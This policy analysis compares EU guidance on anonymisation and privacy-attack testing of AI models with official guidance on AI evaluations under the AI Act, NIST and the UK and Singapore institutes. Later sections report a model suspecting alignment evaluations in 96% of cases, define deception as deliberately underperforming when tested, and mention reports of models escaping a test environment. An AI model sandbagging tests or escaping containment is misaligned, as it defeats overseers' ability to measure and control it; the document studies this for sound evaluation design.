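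These reasons are much weaker for tables that an organisation cleared because of the k-anonymity rating. Many of these tables may still be on the organisation's own servers, where it could withdraw or alter them. The EDPB could have kept the general exemption and asked for a new check of these tables alone. Its decision is also hard to reconcile with the Working Party's own advice that organisations should reassess the risks regularly. For cookies, by contrast, the French and Spanish authorities set deadlines for every site to abandon the old approach. The EDPB's statement does not change the law. If someone can realistically identify people in an old dataset, the data is personal whatever the organisation concluded in 2015.

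### The Digital Omnibus

The law that the new guidelines interpret may soon change. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, one part of which would revise the GDPR and the cookie rule. The part that amends the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), but the data part has not become law.

The Commission wanted to add three sentences to the definition of personal data, as the lawyer Millendorf explains. In substance, they provide that:

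- information is not personal for one organisation merely because another can identify the person;
- it is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use;
- it does not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

The first two are close to EDPS v SRB. The third goes further, because the Court held that data supplied to someone who can identify people is indirectly personal for the supplier as well.

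The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition in a joint opinion, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. The member states soon dropped it. The IAPP reported that a leaked Council draft of 20 February 2026 no longer contained it, and the Council of the EU (2026), in *Digital rulebook*, announced an agreed position on 21 October. That position keeps the present definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, adds that the EDPB would provide technical and legal advice so that organisations apply pseudonymisation and anonymisation consistently. The legislation would then depend more on the kind of guidance that has taken the Board years to produce.

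The Commission proposed letting people set their cookie choice once, for instance in the browser, and requiring websites to respect it. This would have spared people repeated requests for at least six months and made much of the guidance on banner buttons less important. Germany and France opposed the plan, warning of harm to the European economy, and the Council rejected it. The Council would instead keep the ePrivacy Directive and exempt more purposes from consent, including measuring a site's audience and protecting the security of the user's device. Sites would also have to wait four months after a visitor answered before asking again.

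The exemption for audience measurement would overtake part of the Working Party's 2012 opinion, though its authors had themselves suggested such a change.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The European Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy in *Ranking* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. The EDPB may therefore finish its anonymisation guidelines while legislators are still deciding whether to change the definition the guidelines rest on.

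## Data protection guidance on testing AI models

The EDPB took less than four months to issue an opinion on when an AI model counts as anonymous, although it needed years to draft a successor to the 2014 anonymisation opinion. The Irish authority asked the question on 4 September 2024, and *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) followed on 17 December. The GDPR gives the Board eight weeks to answer a national authority's request for an opinion, plus six if the subject is complex, but sets no deadline for guidelines. The French authority and the EDPS have since added their own advice. All three bodies had to apply ideas developed for tables to AI models, which have no rows.

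### How a model can contain personal data

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, software runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next output comes closer to the example. This is how a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. If the same electrician's name and mobile number appear on two hundred web pages in the training text, the weights may well end up at values that make the model complete the name with the number, because that is the correct prediction.

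The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), written for EU institutions, uses the example of a Jane Doe who wants her data deleted from a neural network. Nobody can tell which weights represent her, and the same weights may also represent other people. Because personal data can't be found by reading the weights, testers have to try to extract it to learn whether a large model contains any.

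Data protection authorities disagreed at first about whether AI models can contain personal data. In July 2024 the Hamburg authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data, so people cannot exercise their data protection rights against the model itself. Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that a model is not anonymous if anyone could obtain information about people in the training data by means reasonably likely to be used. Some models fail this standard by design, such as one that a company has adapted to imitate a particular person's voice.

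### What Opinion 28/2024 requires

For a model to be anonymous, two things must be very unlikely for every person in the training data. One is that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model. The other is that someone obtains it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. The EDPB expects most models to need a thorough evaluation before anyone can conclude this, and it lists attacks that a developer might test:

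| Attack | What the attacker tries to do |
|---|---|
| Membership inference | Find out whether someone's record was in the training data |
| Attribute inference | Work out an unknown fact about someone |
| Regurgitation | Make the model repeat its training data |
| Model inversion | Rebuild features of the training data from the model |
| Reconstruction | Recover training records |
| Exfiltration | Draw training data out of the model |

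The Board warns that passing such tests "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It also says that no single measure, including privacy techniques used in training, settles the question. This is a clear improvement on the 2014 ratings table, which gave k-anonymity an unqualified "No".

A developer should document who tested the model, when, how and how extensively, and what the results were. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the protective measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The developer carries the burden of proof, as Doctissimo and Thin did. The Board allows the depth of testing to vary, because a model that anyone can download faces many more attackers than one that a few employees use.

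### The French method

The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) turns the opinion into a procedure. Bouguettaya's article on the CNIL's AI advice, *France*, dates the original French version to 22 July 2025.

A developer first checks for warning signs, such as names in the training data, duplicated or rare records, or a model with many weights and little data. Rare records are a risk because models tend to memorise them early in training. In one of the CNIL's examples, a company trains a model on households' electricity use to recognise their appliances. If only a few households own a certain appliance, the model may be noticeably more confident about those homes than about similar homes outside the data, and an attacker could use the difference to tell which homes were in the training data. One warning sign can be enough to require attack tests, but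 having none doesn't prove that attacks would fail.

The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving to harder ones. Suppose a hospital takes a language model trained on public web text and trains it further on patients' reports, and simple questions then extract some of the web text. The hospital can stop there and treat the reports as equally exposed, or try harder attacks to learn whether they are at risk. The CNIL adds that a model's resistance to one technique is no evidence that it will resist another.

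The CNIL also treats a model separately from the system around it. A company whose model is not anonymous may still offer an anonymous service if users cannot access the model itself and if filters or access limits keep personal data from them. The CNIL always requires attack tests for such a service, but only "in most cases" for a model on its own.

The French authorities are building a tool for these tests. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) describes a joint project for auditing the privacy of AI models, launched in June 2025 by the CNIL, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital expertise centre PEReN and the research project IPoP. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) then invited organisations to try out a software library that attempts to extract data from models or re-identify people in them. A common library would spare each developer from writing its own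 attacks. But if the library finds nothing, the developer still needs to know which leaks it could have detected.

### Two weak spots in the EDPS guidance

The EDPS pairs each risk with possible countermeasures and says its document is not a set of compliance guidelines. Most of the technical advice is conventional, but two items are questionable.

To stop a model from repeating its training data, the EDPS suggests MemFree decoding, which blocks exact copies. The footnote cites a paper by Ippolito and colleagues whose title says that preventing verbatim output "gives a false sense of privacy". A model with such a filter can still disclose the same fact in slightly different words.

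The other item concerns synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones. The EDPS writes that training on such data "will ensure that no real data can be compromised". Someone who steals a synthetic dataset does not get the original records, but may be able to work out who was in them. The EDPS warns about this attack a few lines later, so a careful reader will not be misled. Still, that unqualified promise is the closest any of these texts comes to the old "No" for k-anonymity.

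### How membership inference works

Most research on testing concerns membership inference. It may seem a minor leak, but membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on heart attack patients, anyone who learns that Maria Jansen's record was in the training data learns that she had a heart attack. A strong version of the test works like this:

1. The tester gives the hospital's model Maria's record and notes how confident it is in the correct answer.
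2. The tester trains a number of reference models on similar data. Each uses a random half of the records, so about half of the reference models have seen Maria's.
3. The tester compares the results. Say the reference models that saw her record are usually about 97% confident and the others about 80%. If the hospital's model is 96% confident, it has probably seen her record too.
4. If the evidence passes a threshold that the tester fixed in advance, the tester flags Maria as a member.
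5. The tester repeats this for many records whose status is known, and counts how many training records the attack flags and how many others it flags by mistake.

This applies the with-and-without comparison from the EDPB's 2026 draft to a single inference, whether the person was in the data. Retraining the real model once for every patient would be far too expensive. Brännvall and colleagues suggest that the developer instead set aside a random group of records before training and compare them, as a group, with the records used in training.

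### Why a test result can mislead

A test can overstate or understate a leak. Brännvall and colleagues collected the research on both errors in their November 2026 paper on the EDPB's draft.

One source of error in testing whether a model leaks its training data is the choice of comparison texts. Researchers who study a finished language model often have to guess which texts its developer used, then collect others that it did not use. If the second group consists of newer web pages, for instance, a program can separate the groups by the dates in the text. Das and colleagues examined eight such collections, and in each, an attack that never consulted the model identified the training texts better than the attacks that the researchers were evaluating. A tool that scores well on such a collection may therefore be unable to detect any leak. Splitting the texts at random before training avoids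 the problem, but only the developer can do that.

Averages cause the opposite error by hiding the risk to the most exposed people. In one case that Aerni and colleagues studied, the attack identified 4% of all training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of records not used in training. At the same error rate, it identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. A report containing only the first figure would look reassuring, even though one person had almost no protection. The EDPB requires the risk to be insignificant for everyone in the data, so the result for that person is decisive.

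The result also depends on the tester's data and computing power, so a developer who wants a low number can get one by running a weaker test. In an experiment by Mattern and colleagues on a language model, the attack found 18.9% of training records when the reference model used text from the same source, and 4.9% when it used similar text from elsewhere. In an image test by Brännvall, an attack with 64 reference models found 12.9% of the records. With eight, it found 9.2% or 2.7%, depending on how it estimated the variation between models.

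This matters most for large language models, because training many copies of one is usually impractical. Duan and colleagues tried five attacks that need less computation, and most did little better than guessing, though they noted that stronger attacks might succeed. For these models, finding no leak with such an attack is very weak evidence that there is none.

Deleting the records that a test finds exposed does not solve the problem either. Carlini and colleagues removed the most exposed tenth of the records and trained new models on the rest. Records that had been safe then became exposed to the same attack, probably because they were now the unusual ones.

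### How many people a clean result can hide

Even an unbiased test with a strong attack has a detection limit, the smallest leak it can reliably distinguish from chance. Brännvall and colleagues calculate this limit for an attack that wrongly flags one record in 1,000, applied to 1,000 training records.

If the model leaks nothing, the attack will still flag about one record by chance. It will flag at least three records in 8% of such tests and at least four in 1.9%. The usual rule accepts a false alarm in fewer than 5% of tests, so the tester can report a leak only if the attack flags four or more records.

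Now suppose that the model does expose some people, and that the attack catches every one of them:

| People exposed | Chance that the test reports a leak |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 100% |

With two patients exposed, the hospital would get a clean result about three times in four. Real attacks also miss some of the people exposed. If the attack catches only half of them, 12 people must be exposed for the test to report a leak 95% of the time, and if it catches a tenth, 67 must be exposed. If the model exposes a certain share of records, the number exposed among the 1,000 varies by chance, and the researchers put the limit for a perfect attack at about seven people rather than four.

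A bigger test does not solve this. Testing 100,000 records at the same error rate lowers the limit from 0.67% of the records to 0.036%, but that is still 36 people. A stricter threshold, which produces fewer false flags, helps more. Even so, an attack that never makes a mistake can reliably detect exposure only if about three people in 1,000 are exposed.

The EDPB says in the 2026 draft that a re-identification technique can be successful even if it works against only one person. A bulk test like this one cannot rule out that such a person exists.

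### Treating tests as measuring instruments

Brännvall and colleagues distinguish three types of evidence, which differ in what they can prove:

| Evidence | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Training with differential privacy | An upper limit on the leak, whatever the attack |
| Empirical | A membership inference test | What one attack found under stated conditions |
| Indirect | Records of how the developer trained the model | Grounds for a judgement, but no measurement |

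Only formal evidence covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the strength of its guarantee depends on the privacy parameter ε. With ε at 1, an outsider who thought it 1% likely that Maria was in the data can become at most 2.7% sure, and one who thought it 50% likely can reach about 73%. A setting this strict often makes a large model too inaccurate, so developers choose looser ones. The formal guarantee sets an upper limit on the leak and a successful attack sets a lower one, so the true leak lies somewhere between them.

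Indirect evidence of leakage is easy to collect and is sometimes the only evidence available. A model that performs much better on its training data than on new data is leaking something about the training data. A small gap does not rule out leakage, because a few records may still be exposed.

The researchers mainly propose that testers validate a re-identification test before anyone relies on its result. EU rules require this of laboratories that screen meat for drug residues, whose methods may miss at most 5% of the samples they should catch. For an AI model, testers can plant invented records, known as canaries, in the training data and count how many the test finds. If it misses most of the canaries, its failure to find real patients is little evidence that they can't be re-identified. The researchers also propose that testers settle on the method in advance, work independently of whoever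 decides whether to release the model, and report the detection limit with the result.

Testing AI models will be harder than testing meat. Samples of beef behave much alike, but experiments in the GRAIMATTER project, which studied models leaving secure research environments, found many training settings that seemed safe on one dataset and were highly unsafe on another. Real people's records may not behave like canaries, and no institution yet checks such tests. The proposal comes from a position paper without new experiments, and the researchers' institute, RISE, helps develop LeakPro, an open-source tool for these tests. That interest does not affect the arithmetic, which anyone can repeat.

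### Which earlier faults return

The testing advice is technically much sounder than the 2014 opinion. The EDPB and the CNIL assess models individually, warn that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tried, and tell developers to expect attacks to improve. The EDPS's sentence about synthetic data is an exception, but it applies only to EU institutions.

The guidance still doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. The EDPB wants the likelihood of extraction to be "insignificant" for every person but gives no figure. It tells authorities to consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of tests, but doesn't tell them to consider what the tests could have detected. The CNIL's sheet has the same gap. A developer could therefore run a weak attack on 1,000 records, document it properly and report no leak. A lenient authority might accept that, while a strict one could reject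 any test, because no test can rule out that one person's data is exposed. The Italian authority ruled against Thin even though Thin had commissioned tests, which suggests that the strict reading is a real possibility.

Differential privacy could resolve this, since its guarantee covers each person. The EDPB named it in 2024 as a method that authorities should look for, but Brännvall and colleagues point out that the 2026 draft does not mention it. The CNIL refers to "acceptable levels" of differential privacy without specifying them.

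It is too early to say whether developers follow the advice, and outsiders will find it hard to check. The CNIL requires developers who consider their models anonymous to keep their analysis ready to show an authority, but only recommends sharing it with others. Researchers can attack a model whose weights are public, but without a list of the training records, they face the same problem that spoiled the eight collections.

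The guidance should stay current longer than the 2014 opinion did. The EDPB told authorities to use the criteria in its latest guidelines, so the final anonymisation guidelines will replace the 2014 criteria without a new opinion on AI. The CNIL expects developers to recheck their conclusions regularly, and accepts that a developer may not be at fault if an unforeseeable attack later succeeds. The CNIL can also require a developer to retrain or remove the model. These measures work for a model behind an online service, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

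## Official guidance on AI evaluations in 2026

The data protection authorities' guidance on AI models covers one risk, that a model leaks personal data. AI regulators must address more risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, attacks computer networks or escapes human control. Official bodies in the EU, the US, the UK and Singapore have published documents on testing AI models. Of the documents discussed here, only the EU's AI Act legally requires such tests.

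### The duty in the AI Act

The European Parliament and the Council require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The requirement is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The article does not specify particular tests or a pass mark.

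The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The authorities presume that a developer complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, the developer may rely on a code of practice. If it follows neither, it has to convince the Commission that its own method is adequate.

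### The code of practice

The code in use is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts invited by the Commission, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting for nine months and revised the text after comments from companies, campaign groups and other specialists. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a signatory complies with the EU AI Act.

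The Code's rules on evaluations are in its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. Signatories promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The drafters define best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront "that goes beyond best practice". A developer therefore can't meet the promise only by copying its competitors. The Code does not specify who decides where the forefront lies, but a developer must be able to justify its choice of methods to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

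Signatories must also ensure that their evaluations have internal validity, meaning that the results are accurate for the test setting; external validity, meaning that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside it; and reproducibility, meaning that others can repeat the test and get consistent results. A developer might show internal validity by using large samples, keeping the test questions out of the training data, or measuring statistical power, which is the chance that a test detects a real effect. Unlike the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, the Code mentions statistical power, but only as an example, so a developer may show validity in other ways.

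The Code is more demanding on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. If a model completes a hacking task in 20% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will record a 20% success rate, but a criminal who can try five times will succeed about 67% of the time. Signatories must at least match the skill and effort of the people likely to misuse the model, and must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that the model hides its abilities. The Code suggests giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training.

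The Code does contain numbers, but they are about procedure:

- Testers should have at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.
- A developer must send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
- It may not normally delay outside evaluators' publications by more than 30 business days.

No number defines how much risk is acceptable. Each developer sets its own limits, called risk tiers, and explains why staying within them is safe. The anonymisation guidance has the same gap. But a signatory must settle its limits at least two weeks before releasing the model and show them to the AI Office, whereas an organisation that anonymises data can decide what it considers acceptable after seeing the result.

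### Keeping the Code up to date

The chapter sets no date for its own review. Its lead drafters asked the Commission to announce an updating mechanism together with the Code, with reviews about every two years and emergency changes in rare cases.

The code of practice requires each signatory to reassess its safety framework at least once a year and normally to send the AI Office a new report on its most capable models every six months. The signatory must update the report sooner if testing methods improve materially, or if new developments cast doubt on whether its earlier results apply outside the test. These requirements are much stricter than the EDPB's position on data cleared under the 2014 opinion.

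The drafters also worried that the Act's scope would go out of date. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 of the richest developers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The rules would then apply to many smaller companies.

### Later texts from the AI Office

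Under the Code, a developer must normally hire "adequately qualified" outside evaluators for each systemic risk. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for assessing these evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports that the Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The scores do not determine which tests evaluators should use. Participants suggested changes to the scoring of financial and management independence. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

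The Office has also used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to ask for expert input on "embedded evaluations". The Office has more scientific help than it had a year ago. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose work includes model testing. It is hard to judge whether this is enough. In July 2025 the drafters wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

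### The missing European standards

The "standardised protocols" in Article 55 do not yet exist as a harmonised standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by then. The Commission pointed developers to the Code as a comparable tool, although only a harmonised standard gives them the legal presumption that they comply.

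Standards for other AI systems have taken years to develop. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in safety-critical products. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and legislators then postponed the rules that depended on the standards. The first harmonised standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and checks its work. The other standards were still in development.

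To publish standards faster, CEN and CENELEC can use an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote on a standard if national members support the draft at the consultation stage. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they will then deal with the comments in the next version. Companies get the standard sooner, but it may contain a fault that a commenter has already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC planned to start work on the next version immediately after publication, so such a fault need not last as long as the k-anonymity rating did.

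### American, British and Singaporean texts

NIST, the US standards institute, writes voluntary guidance. In early 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Automated benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software runs and scores. The draft acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and invited comments until 31 March. Princeton researchers replied in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with their findings on the reliability of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They describe these findings as directly relevant to the draft.

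NIST's *New Report* introduces a second NIST publication, on the statistics of benchmark scores. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and gets 60% of the answers right. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But if the model gets the same 60 questions right every time, the repeats add no information, and the margin of error for its score on similar new questions is about 10 points. With a margin that wide, a model that scores 5 points higher than another may not be better.

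NIST proposes using generalized linear mixed models, a family of methods that can estimate how much the questions differ in difficulty and adjust the margin of error accordingly. ExecutiveGov reports that these models measure uncertainty more precisely than the simpler methods most evaluators use, if the evaluator specifies the model correctly.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models itself but has no regulation to enforce. It has said that in its first year it focused on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. It argues that state testers can draw on national security expertise that others lack.

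Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) advises people who run tests, but it excludes adversarial testing, agents and the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to other texts, including the NIST draft and a protocol by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. The interpretation of results is a large omission, because misreading a clean result was one of the main dangers in privacy tests of AI models.

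| Text | Level of detail | Date and provision for review |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | "State of the art", no test named | In force since August 2025; developers may use the Code until a standard exists |
| Code of practice | Properties such as validity; "state of the art" for methods | July 2025; no review date |
| AI Office report on evaluators | Criteria for people, not tests | October 2026; views may change |
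| NIST draft on benchmarks | Practices for one type of test | Early 2026; comments closed in March |
| NIST report on statistics | Names a technique | February 2026 |
| UK AISI on choosing models | A principle for selecting models | Describes the institute's first year |
| Singapore AISI's document | Practices for running tests | July 2026; refers to other texts for agents |

The legally binding text is the vaguest, and the text that names a technique is not binding. NIST's choice of technique is also less risky than the Working Party's rating of k-anonymity, because an evaluator who misuses the NIST method will get a wrong margin of error but not an official assurance that the model is safe.

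### Tests that wear out

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, was one of the best-known tests of whether AI can write software. It gives a model a real bug report from a software project and runs automated tests on the model's repair. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise their scores. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct repairs, which lowers scores.

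The benchmark lasted about 18 months. That is shorter than the two years the Code's drafters suggested between reviews, and less than half the time it took to produce the first harmonised standard. An official text that recommended the benchmark by name in 2025 would have been out of date within a year. The Code names no benchmark, so it was not made wrong by this one's failure.

Benchmarks with faulty or leaked questions could still weaken one of the Code's exemptions. A developer may skip outside evaluators if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks. If faulty tests reject correct answers, two strong models may reach the same ceiling even though one is much more capable. If only the older model had seen the questions in training, the newer one may even look weaker. The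 Code provides some protection by requiring developers to use state-of-the-art benchmarks, consider any other known differences between the models, and allow a safety margin.

NIST has responded to leaked test questions by keeping the data secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the institute's new programme tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. PYMNTS also links the programme's timing to reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Secret questions can't prevent such escapes, which depend on how securely the testers contain a model. The Code covers containment only in general terms.

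Keeping test questions secret also doesn't stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. The UK institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

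The figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 deceived anyone, because a model that suspects a test may behave no differently, but the suspicion does reduce what testers can learn. If the model misbehaves in none of 1,000 test cases, and would behave the same way in and out of tests, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of similar cases. If they can rely only on the 4% of cases in which it did not consider that it might be in a test, they have 40 cases, and the limit rises to about 7%. Those 40 cases may also be unusual.

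The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, and signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk. The Code does not name a technique that works, and a text from July 2025 could hardly have named one for a model from late 2026.

METR's review of Anthropic's own risk assessment suggests another way a conclusion can become outdated. Anthropic had judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An assessment based on limited abilities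 is valid only until the company builds a more capable model, while one based on strong safeguards might still apply.

### What is known about compliance

There is little public evidence on whether developers follow the guidance, and most of it predates enforcement. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' practices with the Code's safety measures in the month the Commission published the Code. It can show how much of the Code companies were already following, but not whether the Code changed their practices.

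Four months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the practices of eight American and Chinese developers with the Code's section on elicitation. It found that some of the methods the drafters suggest were already in use. For example, one entry records that hacking tests had flexible computing limits and that results in tests on weapons of mass destruction were based on five attempts per question. The institute's companion document, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), applied the Code's rules on outside evaluators to the same companies.

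These comparisons apply the Code to every company, although only signatories have promised to follow it. They also depend on what companies disclose. A developer that reports no extra training before a test may have skipped the step or done it without reporting it.

METR's criticism of Anthropic is more detailed, but it isn't a finding that the company broke the Code. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". That is a stricter test than whether the methods were state-of-the-art, because even the best available methods could be inadequate. Anthropic also deserves some credit because its assessment received detailed outside scrutiny at all.

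On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers, found the Office very cooperative before August and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have done their preparation. A request for information is not an accusation, and a Commission official told Tech Policy Press, for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue".

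Outsiders can't survey these evaluations the way researchers survey cookie banners by crawling websites. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office but need only publish summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Under the Code, some outside evaluators should get free access to a model after its release so they can check the developer's claims. However, the developer sets the selection criteria and need not give access to a model that counts as similarly safe. The AI Office can compare what developers promised with what they tested, but Article 55 requires it to keep the information it receives confidential.

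## What the record implies for guidance on AI evaluations

Officials who write guidance on AI evaluations must decide whether to name techniques, who should check a draft and how to keep the text up to date. Data protection authorities faced the same decisions, and their record supports six recommendations. The evidence for these recommendations ranges from a mathematical proof to a few anecdotes.

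### Ask for evidence of a property

In its 2014 table, the Working Party answered "No" to whether singling out is still a risk with k-anonymity, and Cohen and Nissim proved that answer wrong. An AI regulator would repeat the mistake by declaring that a particular benchmark shows a model is safe. It could instead require developers to show that their test has a stated property, for example that it would reveal a certain ability if the model had it.

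The proof is very strong evidence against rating techniques without regard to their settings, but there is much less evidence that assessing them in their settings works. The EDPB replaced its ratings with conditions for a particular dataset only in July 2026, and that text is still a draft. NIST took a similar approach in August with another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals.

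Thin's case is a good reason to hesitate before requiring a property instead of naming a technique. The company had test results, but the data protection authorities had never specified how low the risk had to be. Guidance that requires a property should therefore give a figure, or at least an example of sufficient evidence. A small company may reasonably prefer a named technique that it can apply without specialists. Naming a technique also makes sense where a proof ties it to a property, as with differential privacy at a stated ε. No test for dangerous abilities has such a proof.

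### Have independent teams attack the draft

The Commission adopted its rules for Google's search records in July 2026, and by November two teams had identified real people in the records, with one team spending less than $50. Attacks can also improve rules before they are adopted. The Commission tightened these rules after Google's engineers attacked the April draft.

A team attacking a draft evaluation rule would need a model instead of a dataset. The team could train a model to have a dangerous ability and hide it, then run the draft's tests on that model. If the tests don't detect the ability, they are too weak.

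The Commission also relied on advice that outsiders cannot examine. Its criteria for unacceptable risk came from a report by a single anonymisation expert, and Sánchez and colleagues point out that the Commission has disclosed neither the report nor the expert's name. The US government has been more secretive. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that in August the White House finished a framework for testing advanced models but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them.

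The search records are direct evidence for attacking drafts, but they are only one case. The evidence for publishing expert advice is weaker, because the Commission kept the April draft's basic design even though researchers had criticised the draft in public.

Openness can also be risky. A published set of questions about biological weapons may help someone build such a weapon, and developers may train their models on the questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous data and ways around a model's safeguards. A regulator could publish its experts' reasoning with the same exceptions.

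### Require error rates and detection limits

This recommendation has the firmest support because it follows from arithmetic. Brännvall and colleagues showed that a typical privacy test can easily miss two exposed patients among 1,000. Tests of dangerous abilities have the same problem.

Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A tester who makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing no successes, and may report that the model cannot do the task. A criminal who makes 50 attempts with the same model has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The report would be much more useful if the tester added that 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%.

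Other regulators already ask for such figures. Brännvall and colleagues cite the independent validation of models in banking and the EU's rules on medical laboratory tests, which cover the detection limit. AI institutes from nine countries and the EU agree in principle, stating jointly in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that uncertainty estimates are critical for statistical validity.

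A full detection limit is much harder to establish for an ability than for a drug residue, because a laboratory can add a known amount of a drug to meat, but nobody has a model with a known amount of dangerous ability. Testers can plant a hidden ability and count how often they find it, but an ability that arises in ordinary training may be harder to find, so a precise figure based on planted abilities could mislead. The 14% in the example can be calculated without planting abilities, as long as the attempts are independent and the model is not holding back, so regulators could require that kind of figure now.

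### Keep principles apart from a dated annex

The Working Party's 2012 opinion sorts cookies by purpose and is still in use. Its 2014 ratings of particular techniques contained an error, which the EDPB has not corrected in the about seven years since the error was proved. A regulator could put its lasting requirements in one text and the technical details in a short annex with a version number, a review date and the name of the team responsible for it.

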